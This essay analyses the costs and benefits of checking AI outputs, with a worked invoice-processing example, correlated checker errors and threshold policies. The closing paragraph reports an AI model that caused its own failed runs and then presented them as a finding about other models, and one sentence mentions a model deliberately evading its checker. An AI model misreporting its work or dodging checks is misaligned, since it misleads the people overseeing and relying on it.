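| Policy | Invoices the clerk reviews | Errors that escape | Cost per invoice |
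|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 500 | $5.10 |
| Machine check, then clerk | 775 | 260 | $2.88 |
| Clerk checks everything | 10,000 | 100 | $3.10 |

The two-stage check costs 2 cents for the machine, 15.5 cents for the clerk's time, 4.8 cents for repairs and $2.65 for escaped errors. A clerk's check pays for itself when more than 2.5% of the invoices checked are wrong. The two-stage check is the cheapest policy because 39% of the flagged invoices are wrong, but only 2.2% of the unflagged ones are.

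The two-stage check saves only a little over the full check, and the saving depends on L. With the two-stage check, 2.6% of all invoices go through with errors, compared with 1% for the full check, so its cost rises faster as L increases. When L is above about $116, the full check is cheaper. If L were $202, as in the earlier example with a rare factory shutdown, the full check would cost $4.10 per invoice and the two-stage check $5.48. Few firms can estimate L well enough to tell $102 from $116, so a cautious firm could reasonably keep the full check.

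False alarms matter less here than they did for the clerk, because a flag only triggers a $2 review. The two-stage check costs no more than the full one as long as the machine flags no more than about 17% of correct invoices.

The calculation assumes that the clerk catches the same share of errors among flagged and unflagged invoices, but the machine probably finds errors that the clerk would also find easily. Suppose the clerk catches 95% of the flagged errors and 57.5% of the others, which is still 80% overall. The two-stage check then costs about $2.43 per invoice, and the full check is cheaper only if L exceeds $161. The firm loses less by sending the clerk only the flagged invoices when the machine and the clerk find the same errors easy.

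### Errors that two checkers share

For two machine checks, shared strengths are a disadvantage, because the second check is supposed to catch what the first one misses. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) give the share of errors that both checks miss:

miss rate of A × miss rate of B + covariance

The covariance measures whether A and B tend to miss the same errors. It is positive if they do, negative if each tends to catch the errors the other tends to miss, and zero if A's chance of missing an error is unrelated to B's.

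Suppose half of the wrong invoices are clear scans and half are poor ones. The machine check misses 10% of the errors on clear scans and 70% of those on poor scans, which averages 40%. If the firm runs the same check again, and the two runs' misses are independent within each type of scan, both runs miss 1% of the errors on clear scans and 49% of those on poor scans. The average is 25%, higher than the 16% you get by multiplying 40% by 40%. If the second check instead missed 70% of the errors on clear scans and 10% of those on poor scans, only 7% of errors would get past both checks. The next table assumes that the second check also costs $0.02 and raises the share of correct invoices flagged to 9.75%.

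| Second machine check | Errors that both miss | Errors that escape after the clerk's review | Cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% (first check alone) | 260 | $2.88 |
| Misses exactly the same errors | 40% | 260 | $2.99 |
| Same check run again | 25% | 200 | $2.40 |
| Unrelated misses | 16% | 164 | $2.05 |
| Opposite strengths | 7% | 128 | $1.70 |

Littlewood and colleagues prove that repeating one method never does better than independent checks would, and does worse whenever some errors are harder to find than others. They illustrate this result with an experiment in which computer science students looked for 16 planted faults in two simulated railway signalling programs, some by reading the code and others by running tests. Based on the students' miss rates, two rounds of reading would leave 24.4% of the faults undetected and two rounds of testing would leave 30.6%, but one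 round of each would leave only 18.9%. Readers missed 70% of the faults involving train routes, compared with 29% for testers, but testers missed a larger share of the other faults than readers did.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since two accurate models would both give the right answer and both be marked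 wrong.

A second model used as a checker would miss a smaller share of errors than these percentages, because it is sometimes right where the first model is wrong. Suppose the invoice firm has a second model read every invoice, and a program flags any disagreement. If the second model is wrong on half of the invoices that the first gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong amount 60% of the time when both are wrong, the check misses 30% of the first model's errors. It would still catch more than the $0.02 check.

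Taking a vote among many models is less promising. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always pick it. Weaker models probably outvoted the best one on some questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Surprising events make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some of that correlation would exist even between unrelated models.

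Other studies had models judge answers directly. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 openly available models on nine benchmarks. They scored each checker by how much accuracy rises when only the answers it accepts are kept. The invoice firm's machine check raises accuracy from 95% to 97.8%, a gain of 2.8 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. The more a checker's own answers resembled those of the model it checked, the more wrong answers it accepted. Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they already check their work while answering. This fits Ahuja's finding that a self-check pass barely reduced the need for human review.

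Checking helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles, and less with factual questions, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered. By analogy, a second model is likely to help more with checking an invoice's arithmetic than with reading a smudged digit.

The evidence is mixed on whether models are worse at checking their own work than other models' work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even though they could not see who had written them. But in *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested step-by-step checking of difficult mathematics, GPT-5 found errors in its own work more reliably than in Gemini 2.5 Pro's. All three checkers in that comparison spotted the weakest model's errors most easily. A checker that does well on one model's errors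 may therefore do worse when that model is replaced by a stronger one.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of them and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 and missed 65, or 43%. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed 36%, so the covariance of their misses was about 0.07. Two Claude sessions together found 64 errors, so replacing the second session with GPT-5.4 caught a third more with the same number of reviews.

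The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from its being a different model. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. Claude's results also varied widely, from 29 to 56 errors per run. Song used a program to decide which findings matched a planted error and did not check its decisions by hand. About seven in ten findings matched no planted error, although some of those may have been real faults. A person who followed up every finding would spend most of their time on apparent false alarms.

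These measurements partly support Catalini's warning that using AI to check AI creates false confidence. A second model does catch errors, but a firm that multiplies the two miss rates will overestimate how many it catches. The safest way to avoid shared mistakes is to base the second check on different evidence, such as the purchase order or the sum of the lines. The firm can also plant errors and count how many both checks miss. All of this applies to ordinary mistakes, and the formula would be little help against a model that deliberately avoided its checker.

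### When to accept, reject or escalate

If the machine check gives a score instead of a flag, the firm can accept each output, reject it or escalate it to a better check. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that with calibrated scores, the best policy needs only two thresholds. The firm accepts outputs that score above the higher threshold, rejects those below the lower one and escalates the rest.

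The break-even rates worked out earlier give the invoice firm its two thresholds. It should accept invoices scoring above 97.5%, enter those scoring below about 77% by hand and send the rest to the clerk. Manual entry costs the firm the same whether or not the AI was right. In Kiyani and colleagues' version, a rejection is penalized only if the answer was right, but there are still two thresholds.

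Scores are often badly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as outputs arrive. The user sets the largest share of wrong outputs that the system may accept, for example 15%. Each time the better check reveals a wrong output, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold if the output's score was above it and lowers it otherwise. Steps up are 85/15 times as large as steps down, so the threshold settles where the system accepts about 15% of wrong outputs. A similar rule controls how many right outputs the system rejects.

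The algorithm also sends a few randomly chosen accepted and rejected outputs to the better check. Without these audits, it could accept almost everything without ever detecting its errors. The audits guarantee a limit on each error rate, and this limit approaches the target as the number of outputs grows.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, checking each digit as the model proposed it. They set the same target for wrong digits accepted and correct digits rejected.

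| Policy | Puzzles solved | Better checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Target of 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Target of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Target of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Target of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Better check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With a 1% target, the system used 46% fewer of the better checks than checking every time. Checking every time solved only 1.1 percentage points more of the puzzles and took 2.45 more checks per puzzle, while moving from a 10% target to a 5% target gained 3.1 points for 0.82 more checks. The savings were smaller on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, where the weaker check's scores were less decisive. On those problems, the system reached 60% accuracy with two better checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

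The limits apply to the average over all outputs, so the system can stay within them while accepting far more errors on difficult work. They also don't limit the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which depends on how common errors are. This matters when a model generates many attempts at a hard problem and a checker picks out the good ones. If one attempt in 100 is right, a checker that passes 95% of right attempts and 5% of wrong ones lets through about five wrong attempts for every right one. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) calls this a contamination trap.

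A single cheap checker may suit easy work but not hard work. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) therefore let an algorithm choose between two small models, which cost 10% and 20% as much as a better check. The algorithm chooses a model more often if its scores have been accurate relative to their cost, then applies Kiyani and colleagues' two thresholds. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each problem, and the target rates were 20% for accepting wrong answers and 20% for rejecting right ones. The table compares the method with whichever of the two models did better alone.

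| Task | Problems | Accuracy, both models | Accuracy, one model | Cost, both models | Cost, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 400 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 0.308 | 0.343 |
| Logic puzzles | 200 | 85.5% | 75.0% | 0.366 | 0.372 |
| Trivia | 400 | 83.3% | 80.5% | 0.278 | 0.293 |
| Algebra | 600 | 96.7% | 93.8% | 0.263 | 0.272 |

The method cost 63% to 74% less than using the better check every time, but only 2% to 10% less than using the cheaper model alone. Costs are measured per answer checked, as a fraction of the cost of one better check. The method met both error targets on all four tasks. Each model alone accepted too many wrong answers, and on the mathematics problems one model accepted 77% of them.

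It is unclear how much of this came from choosing between models, because the new method also used the agreement between the five answers, which the original single-model procedure does not. That agreement was probably important in mathematics, where the small models gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83. The reported costs are also hard to reconcile. The mathematics figure implies that the algorithm chose the cheaper model about 87% of the time, but Hajihashemi and Shen give the probability of choosing it as 55% on easy problems and 19% on hard ones. At those rates the cost would be at least 0.34, and the saving would disappear. The "better check" for mathematics and trivia was GPT-4o, which comes from the same company as the model that wrote the answers, so the two may have shared some errors.

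### Checks in work with many steps

An AI that works in steps can build on its own mistakes. If each step introduces an error 1% of the time and nothing corrects it, 9.6% of the results are wrong after ten steps and 39% after 50. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a chain in which each step first checks the work it receives. If m is the share of work that arrives wrong, g the chance of a new error and d the detection rate, the share that leaves the step wrong is:

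g + (1 − g)(1 − d)m

Over many steps, this share settles at g / (g + d − gd). With a 1% chance of a new error at each step, a check that catches 60% of inherited errors holds the share at about 1.7%. Even a perfect check leaves 1%, because the latest step has not been checked yet. The formula assumes that each check is equally likely to catch an old error, however many checks that error has already passed. In practice, an error that has passed three checks is probably hard to see, so the true share would be higher.

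The model also shows when to pay for a more expensive check at a given step. The extra cost must be less than:

L × (1 − g) × m × increase in the detection rate

Suppose an error in incoming work costs $100 if the check misses it. Replacing a $0.02 check that catches 60% of errors with a $2 check that catches 80% pays only if more than about 10% of the incoming work is wrong. A cheap check that relies on the same tool as the work, such as the program that runs software tests, also fails when that tool breaks. Anand and Singh work out how strongly a firm should suspect such a fault before it switches to an independent reviewer, but they tested the rule only in simulations with invented costs.

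A firm that can afford one check has to choose between an early check and one at the end. Suppose both cost the same and have the same detection rate. Let p₁ be the error rate of the first step and p₂ that of the later steps. Repairing an error costs r if the firm finds it straight away, but an early error costs R if the firm finds it only at the end, because someone has to redo the later steps. The early check saves R − r on each early error it catches. The final check also catches late errors, and saves L − r on each. The early check is therefore better when:

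p₁(R − r) > p₂(L − r)

At the invoice firm, the AI reads the invoice, matches it to an order and schedules the payment. If undoing all three steps costs $20, the left side is 5% × $18, or 90 cents. Checking right after the reading step is better only if matching and scheduling add errors to fewer than 0.9% of invoices.

If the firm already has a clerk at the end, a second check after the reading step is worth less. An early error then costs $36.40 on average, because the clerk catches 80% of such errors at $20 each and the rest cost $102. Using this figure for L in the break-even formula raises the threshold for a second clerk from 2.5% to 7.3%, so the firm should not hire one. The two-stage machine check would still pay for itself, because it costs 17.5 cents per invoice and saves about 83 cents, if the final clerk's misses are independent of the earlier ones.

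An early check is most valuable when many later outputs depend on one result. If an AI enters a new supplier's bank details incorrectly and payments for 50 invoices go to the wrong account before anyone notices, L is 50 times as large. When L is $5,100, a $2 check pays for itself at any error rate above 0.05%.

Late checks can cover more. In *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly* (1997), Chevalier and Wein studied this at a Hewlett-Packard factory that tested every circuit board three times, first measuring the individual components, then running the board under simulated working conditions, and finally testing the assembled product. Later tests found subtler defects, but the causes were harder to trace and repair. Managers estimated that inspection made up about half of the manufacturing cost and suspected they were testing too much.

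Chevalier and Wein calculated the cost of testing, repairs and defects reaching customers for all eight combinations of the three tests.

| Board type | Tests to keep | Reduction in inspection cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Components and finished product | 20% |
| 2 | Working conditions only | 23% |
| 3 | Working conditions and finished product | 6.5% |

For two of the three types, the cheapest plan dropped the earliest test. About 55% of the components that test rejected were good, and each false alarm cost as much as a real defect because technicians had to rule out every possible cause. The best plan also differed between boards with different defects, so one arrangement of checks is unlikely to suit all of an organisation's AI work.

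The savings are estimates based partly on engineers' judgements of how many defects each test caught. Chevalier and Wein could not collect enough data to optimise the tests' pass limits and locations together. The factory used a simplified version for about two years and dropped the component test for several new boards, although its managers had been inclined to use that test more. Its engineers believed the changes saved a significant amount but could not measure the savings.

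## What it costs to lower the error rate, and what that does to the need for checks

Checks deal with errors the AI has already made. A firm can also pay for an AI that makes fewer errors, and if the error rate falls far enough, the firm can stop checking. The table lists the main ways to lower the rate. The firm pays a fixed cost once, however many outputs it processes, and a running cost for every output.

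| Method | Fixed cost | Running cost | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Testing and switching | Higher fee | Errors caused by missing or unreadable input |
| More computation per answer | Little | Longer reasoning or repeated answers | Errors the model makes every time |
| Clearer instructions and worked examples | Staff time to write and test them | Longer inputs | Cases unlike the examples |
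| Retrieval (finding relevant records and giving them to the model) | Building the search system | Searches and longer inputs | Wrong record found, or right record misread |
| Fine-tuning (further training on the firm's own examples) | Collecting examples and training | Fee for the custom model | New kinds of input |
| Narrower tasks | Redesigning the work | More calls to the model | Errors in combining the parts |

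These methods can leave many errors. For example, the legal research tools with hallucination rates of 17% to 33% already searched for sources before answering.

### What an avoided error is worth

If a firm checks every output, the saving from avoiding one error depends on whether the checker would have caught it. On average it is:

dr + (1 − d)L

For the invoice firm, this is $22. If the firm checks nothing, every error goes uncaught, so avoiding one saves the full loss L, or $102. An improvement that brings the error rate below the break-even rate of 2.5% also saves the cost of the checks. The table shows what the firm would save by lowering its error rate from the present 5%, before paying for the improvement.

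| New error rate | Cheapest policy | Cost per invoice | Saving per invoice | Saving on 10,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Full check | $2.88 | $0.22 | $2,200 |
| 3% | Full check | $2.66 | $0.44 | $4,400 |
| 2% | No checks | $2.04 | $1.06 | $10,600 |
| 1% | No checks | $1.02 | $2.08 | $20,800 |
| 0.5% | No checks | $0.51 | $2.59 | $25,900 |

Cutting the error rate to 1% removes four times as many errors as cutting it to 4%, but saves more than nine times as much money. Almost all of the $20,800 saving comes from stopping the checks, which cost $20,000 a month, and the other $800 is saved on repairs. The suppliers are no better off, because the AI's 100 remaining errors all get through unchecked, as many as the clerk missed when checking invoices with 500 errors.

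A firm that judges each small improvement separately can miss a good investment. Suppose a vendor charges 30 cents per invoice for each percentage point it takes off the error rate. The first point saves only 22 cents, so the firm declines the offer. But buying all four points would cost $1.20 and save $2.08. Small improvements are worth even less if the clerk catches a smaller share of errors as they become rarer.

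Volume decides whether a fixed cost pays. Suppose a project costs $60,000, adds no running cost and stays useful for a year. The monthly volume has to be greater than:

fixed cost / (months of use × saving per output)

The firm needs about 22,700 invoices a month to recover the project's cost if the error rate falls to 4%, but only about 2,400 if it falls to 1%. With 10,000 invoices a month, the project loses $33,600 over the year at a 4% error rate and gains $189,600 at 1%. A firm with 1,000 invoices a month should reject the project in either case, but it could still pay up to $2.08 extra per invoice for a model with a 1% error rate.

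### Worked examples and stronger models

Adding examples to the instructions can remove many errors with little effort. In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Gómez and Sánchez (2026) tested this on 2,400 synthetic Spanish electricity bills in six layouts. They scored two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small, with F1, which falls when a model extracts wrong values or misses values.

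| Method | Calls per invoice | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 1 | 78.4% | 82.9% |
| One worked example | 1 | 90.1% | 94.9% |
| Three worked examples | 1 | 97.6% | 96.1% |
| Separate questions for each field | 83 | 95.5% | 95.3% |

Asking about the fields separately took 83 times as many calls and scored lower than giving the model three examples. Changing the settings that control the randomness of Gemini's answers changed the score by less than 0.6 points across 19 combinations. The rows do not all cover the same layouts, because Gómez and Sánchez left out any layout they had used as an example. But the test with three examples included the layout that had been hardest without examples and excluded the easiest, so easier invoices probably don't explain the gain.

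Even when the F1 score is high, many invoices can contain an error. With three examples, about 4% of the values Gemini extracted were wrong, and the invoices had an average of 57 fields. If those errors were independent, only about one invoice in nine would be completely right. In practice, the errors were concentrated in certain fields. In a similar test with three other examples, 62% of the fields were at least 99% accurate, while a few, such as the supplier's website and the energy rate, were often wrong. The invoice firm would mostly care about the amount and the bank account.

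Gómez and Sánchez give no prices, but current list prices allow a rough estimate. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Tokens are the short pieces of text a model processes. The next table assumes an invoice takes 4,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and each worked example adds 4,000 input tokens. The last column shows how far the error rate must fall to repay the cost if the firm keeps checking everything.

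| Purchase | Cost per invoice | Fall in the error rate that repays it |
|---|---|---|
| One reading by the model | 7.2 cents | 0.33 percentage points |
| Three worked examples | 9.6 cents | 0.44 points |
| 10,000 extra tokens of reasoning | 40 cents | 1.8 points |

For short tasks like this, even a leading model costs much less than a $2 check, so a firm that already pays for checks should at least test such a model. The firm may still gain nothing. Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that its advantage lies in long or difficult tasks.

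Price is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. *TimeStampEval* (2025) reports the total cost and the cost per correct answer for seven models in a small pilot test of search accuracy. GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest cost per correct answer, at 3.7 cents, but the figures imply that it got only three answers right. Gemini 2.5 Pro got nine right at 9 cents each, and GPT-4.1 also got nine right, at 24.5 cents each. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of nano cost 70 cents more and produced six more correct answers, or about 12 cents for each additional one. Nano was therefore the wrong choice for anyone who would lose more than 12 cents from an error.

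### Narrower tasks and repeated answers

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The instructions explained the strategy, and each call to the model chose only the next move. For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away badly formatted or unusually long answers, because the model was more often wrong in those cases. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

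If each answer is wrong with probability p, errors are independent and all the wrong answers agree with each other, a vote that requires a lead of k picks the wrong answer with probability:

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a required three-vote lead, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is about one in a billion. The system settled most moves after three valid answers. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the more expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they had answered each step only once and never made an error.

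The method relies on errors being nearly independent. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. But in the full run, some moves went wrong repeatedly, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Repeated errors are probably more common with invoices, because a smudged digit looks the same at every reading. The next table applies the formula to the invoice firm. The last column shows the case where the model makes the same mistake every time on half of the invoices it gets wrong.

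| Lead required | Readings per invoice | Error rate if errors are independent | Error rate if half of the errors repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Two votes | About 2 | 0.28% | 2.57% |
| Three votes | About 3 | 0.01% | 2.50% |

If the errors are independent, requiring a lead of two would let the firm stop checking and save $2.82 per invoice, before the cost of the extra readings. If half of the errors repeat, the firm still has to check everything and saves only 54 cents. The second case is closer to what Jin and colleagues found on real invoices, where models often gave the same wrong value each time.

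### When each reduction costs more than the last

Extra computation usually brings smaller and smaller gains. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) tested how well models carry a change through the rest of a document. Performance largely levelled off at four or five calls, but the cost of the GPT models kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of calls.

*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why this can happen with yes-or-no questions. For a single question, the error rate falls exponentially with spending, so each extra dollar cuts it by about the same proportion. This assumes the firm can ask as often as it likes and that the models do better than chance. How fast the error rate falls depends on the question. By the paper's measure, an answer from a model that is right 95% of the time on a question carries about 33 times as much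 information as one from a model that is right 60% of the time.

The average error rate across many questions can fall much more slowly, because the hardest questions take up a growing share of the spending. In one case the theorem covers, the error rate is inversely proportional to spending, so halving it means doubling the budget. A firm with a fixed set of models and a limited number of calls also reaches a floor, because some errors remain even when it combines the answers in the best way. To get below that floor, it needs a model that adds information the others lack. On four of the tasks Khalaf and colleagues tested, two or three well-chosen models did as well as the full set.

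Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, build rising costs into a model of a firm with junior workers and experts. In one version, the firm can pay to lower the AI's error rate from p₀ to p, at a cost proportional to:

p₀/p − 1

Xu and colleagues assume that no investment can remove every error, so the cost of lowering the error rate p grows without limit as p approaches zero. They do not estimate the cost curve from data. In their numerical examples, the firm invests in a lower error rate only when the price is low enough, and it then also gives the AI more kinds of task. But workers in their automation model must check every AI output whatever the error rate is, so a lower error rate reduces the time they spend redoing wrong outputs but not the time they spend checking.

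Let G be the invoice firm's cost per invoice of halving its error rate from 5% to 2.5%. With this cost curve, the next halving costs 2G and the one after that 4G. The error rate with the lowest total cost is the square root of 0.05G/22 with a full check, and the square root of 0.05G/102 with no checks. The table includes the cost of the improvement.

| Cost of the first halving (G) | Best error rate with a full check | Total cost | Best error rate with no checks | Total cost |
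|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 1.5% | $2.56 | 0.7% | $1.33 |
| $0.50 | 3.4% | $2.98 | 1.6% | $2.69 |
| $1.00 | 4.8% | $3.10 | 2.2% | $3.52 |

The firm should buy a lot of accuracy and stop checking if accuracy is cheap, but buy almost none and keep the clerk if it is expensive. The two plans cost the same when G is about 68 cents, where the best error rate is 1.8% without checks and 3.9% with them. On this cost curve, a rate between 1.8% and 3.9% is never the best target at any price.

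### Iyidogan and Ozkes on cheap and accurate models

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model a market in which competing firms buy answers from an AI model, verify them and sell them to users. Each firm chooses a model and how much effort to spend on verification. In their invented example, the cheaper model is wrong 20% of the time and costs 0.05 per answer, while the more accurate one is wrong 13% of the time and costs 0.30. An effort of e costs e²/8 and lowers the error rate to:

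initial error rate × e^(−0.7 × effort)

In this formula, the first e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Ordinary users gain 1 from a right answer and lose 1.5 from a wrong one. High-stakes users, such as lawyers or doctors, gain 3 and lose 10. All users pay the same price, and the market settles on the model and effort that are best for the average user.

Users cannot see how carefully a firm verifies its answers, but they leave for good after a wrong one. A firm therefore verifies carefully only if it expects enough future profit from keeping a customer. To earn that profit, it has to charge more than the model's fee and the cost of verification combined.

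Iyidogan and Ozkes find that the cheaper model with more verification is best when less than about 26% of users are high-stakes, and the more accurate model is best above that share. Solving their equations at 26% gives the following results.

| | Cheaper model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before verification | 20% | 13% |
| Verification effort | 1.43 | 0.98 |
| Error rate after verification | 7.4% | 6.6% |
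| Model fee | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Verification and markup | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Price to the user | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The more accurate model's fee is 0.25 higher, but the price to users rises by only 0.08 because the firm needs less verification and charges a smaller markup. As the share of high-stakes users grows, the lower error rate becomes worth the higher price.

Verification effort falls by about a third when the market switches models. Iyidogan and Ozkes state that effort always rises with the share of high-stakes users, but their proof assumes the model doesn't change. At the highest level of effort, about 1.97, their formula gives error rates of 5% for the cheaper model and 3.3% for the more accurate one, although they write that the rate drops below 2%.

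The 26% threshold depends heavily on how the market works. If users could see the firm's effort and didn't leave after an error, the firm would need no markup and an error would not destroy the value of future answers. With the same fees, error rates and users, the more accurate model would be best only if more than about 83% of users were high-stakes. A company that checks AI outputs for its own use is closer to this second case, so the 26% threshold in this example overstates its reason to pay for the more accurate model.

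The example also leaves out any fixed cost of checking. In it, the effort spent on checking can shrink gradually towards zero, whereas the invoice firm pays its clerk $2 per invoice until it stops checking. A better model can therefore save the firm a large amount all at once by letting it stop the checks.

### Juran, Crosby and the zero-defects dispute

Joseph Juran described an economic optimum for quality. As defects become rarer, the cost of failures falls, but the cost of preventing and finding the remaining defects rises, so total cost is lowest at some defect rate above zero. The curve in Xu and colleagues' model has the same shape.

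Philip Crosby, author of *Quality Is Free* (1979), rejected acceptable defect rates in favor of a zero-defects standard. He argued that doing work right the first time costs less than dealing with mistakes. Deming opposed zero-defects slogans aimed at workers, arguing that most defects come from the system, which managers control. But he agreed that removing the causes of defects lowers costs, and he wanted firms never to stop improving.

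Much of the dispute concerns the last few defects. Juran's optimal defect rate is above zero if removing them becomes increasingly expensive. But if a firm can permanently remove the cause of each defect at a limited cost, the saving continues for as long as the process runs, and any fix eventually pays for itself. Juran later accepted that in highly automated production, the lowest cost could be at or near zero defects.

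Recovering the cost of a fix can take a very long time. Suppose the invoice firm can spend $1,000 to remove a fault that spoils five invoices a month. If the firm checks nothing, the fix saves $510 a month and pays for itself in two months. If it checks every invoice, the fix saves $110 a month and takes about nine months to pay for itself. If the fault spoils only one invoice a year, a firm that checks nothing needs almost ten years to recover the $1,000, and few AI systems will stay in use unchanged for that long.

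The evidence from factories is inconclusive. Schiffauerova and Thomson's review found that most quality programmes do not track quality costs, so few firms could say at what defect rate their own costs are lowest. Several factories in Papadakis's cases continued to need full inspection for years, which counts against a simple zero-defects view but doesn't show whether more prevention would have been worth its cost.

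For AI, the answer depends on where an error comes from. Crosby's and Deming's assumptions fit faults in the firm's own process, such as a dirty scanner or an ambiguous instruction. In Gómez and Sánchez's study, the program that converted the bills to text could not read words in the margins or inside images. No model could recover those words from the text, but a better converter would fix the problem for every model. Juran's assumptions fit the errors of a rented model, because the firm pays for higher accuracy on every output and the price rises as errors become rarer. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* treats AI accuracy the same way.

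Neither side had to consider a supplier whose prices fall as quickly as those of AI models. A fault that is too expensive to remove this year may disappear with next year's model at no extra cost. An update can also undo an earlier fix, for example if a new model interprets the firm's instructions differently.

### Falling prices and the value of waiting

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after models first reach a score, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter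 after two years.

The rate at which prices fall also varies between tests. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. Prices fell by 50% to 52% a quarter in mathematics and by 39% to 43% in games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites separate estimates that prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

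Suppose an AI system already reads invoices with a 1% error rate but costs $10 more per invoice than the firm's present model. The firm should keep checking its invoices until the extra cost falls below $2.08, then switch. That would take about seven months at Epoch's average rate of price decline, about four months at the fastest quarterly rate, and a year at the slowest. If the extra cost fell 3.23-fold a year, it would take 16 months.

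The firm could also build a custom system now. Suppose it costs $60,000, takes two months and lowers the error rate to 1%. It then saves $20,800 a month until an ordinary model can do the same for a negligible extra fee. The project pays only if that model is at least this many months away:

building time + fixed cost / monthly saving

The result is just under five months. If the custom system lowers the error rate only to 4%, the result is more than two years, so the firm should almost certainly wait. A custom project with a small benefit is a poor investment when general models are improving quickly.

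Waiting for the ordinary model costs the firm less when clerks check the invoices. If the firm had no clerks and used every invoice unchecked, the better system would save $40,800 a month, and the project would pay for itself if the ordinary model were more than three and a half months away. The firm can also start with work that will stay useful after it changes models, such as repairing its scanners or collecting old invoices with confirmed amounts as test cases. Fine-tuning an old model is more likely to lose its value.

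Epoch's estimate is of limited use in deciding whether to wait, because it measures how quickly a score becomes cheaper once some model has reached it, not how soon a model will reach a new level of accuracy. If no system yet reads the firm's poor scans with a 1% error rate, the firm can learn little from the price trend about when one will. The cost of a clerk's time also won't fall 13-fold a year, so the firm's total costs will fall much less if it has to keep checking.

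### Why a better benchmark score may not reduce a firm's errors

A model can improve on benchmarks without making fewer mistakes on a particular firm's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons. Benchmarks often use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Many benchmarks also measure progress over earlier models rather than performance against the standard a human worker has to meet.

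Hong and colleagues tested leading models on Epoch's own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them as they would an employee. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Despite the models' high benchmark scores, someone at Epoch would still have had to check and correct their work.

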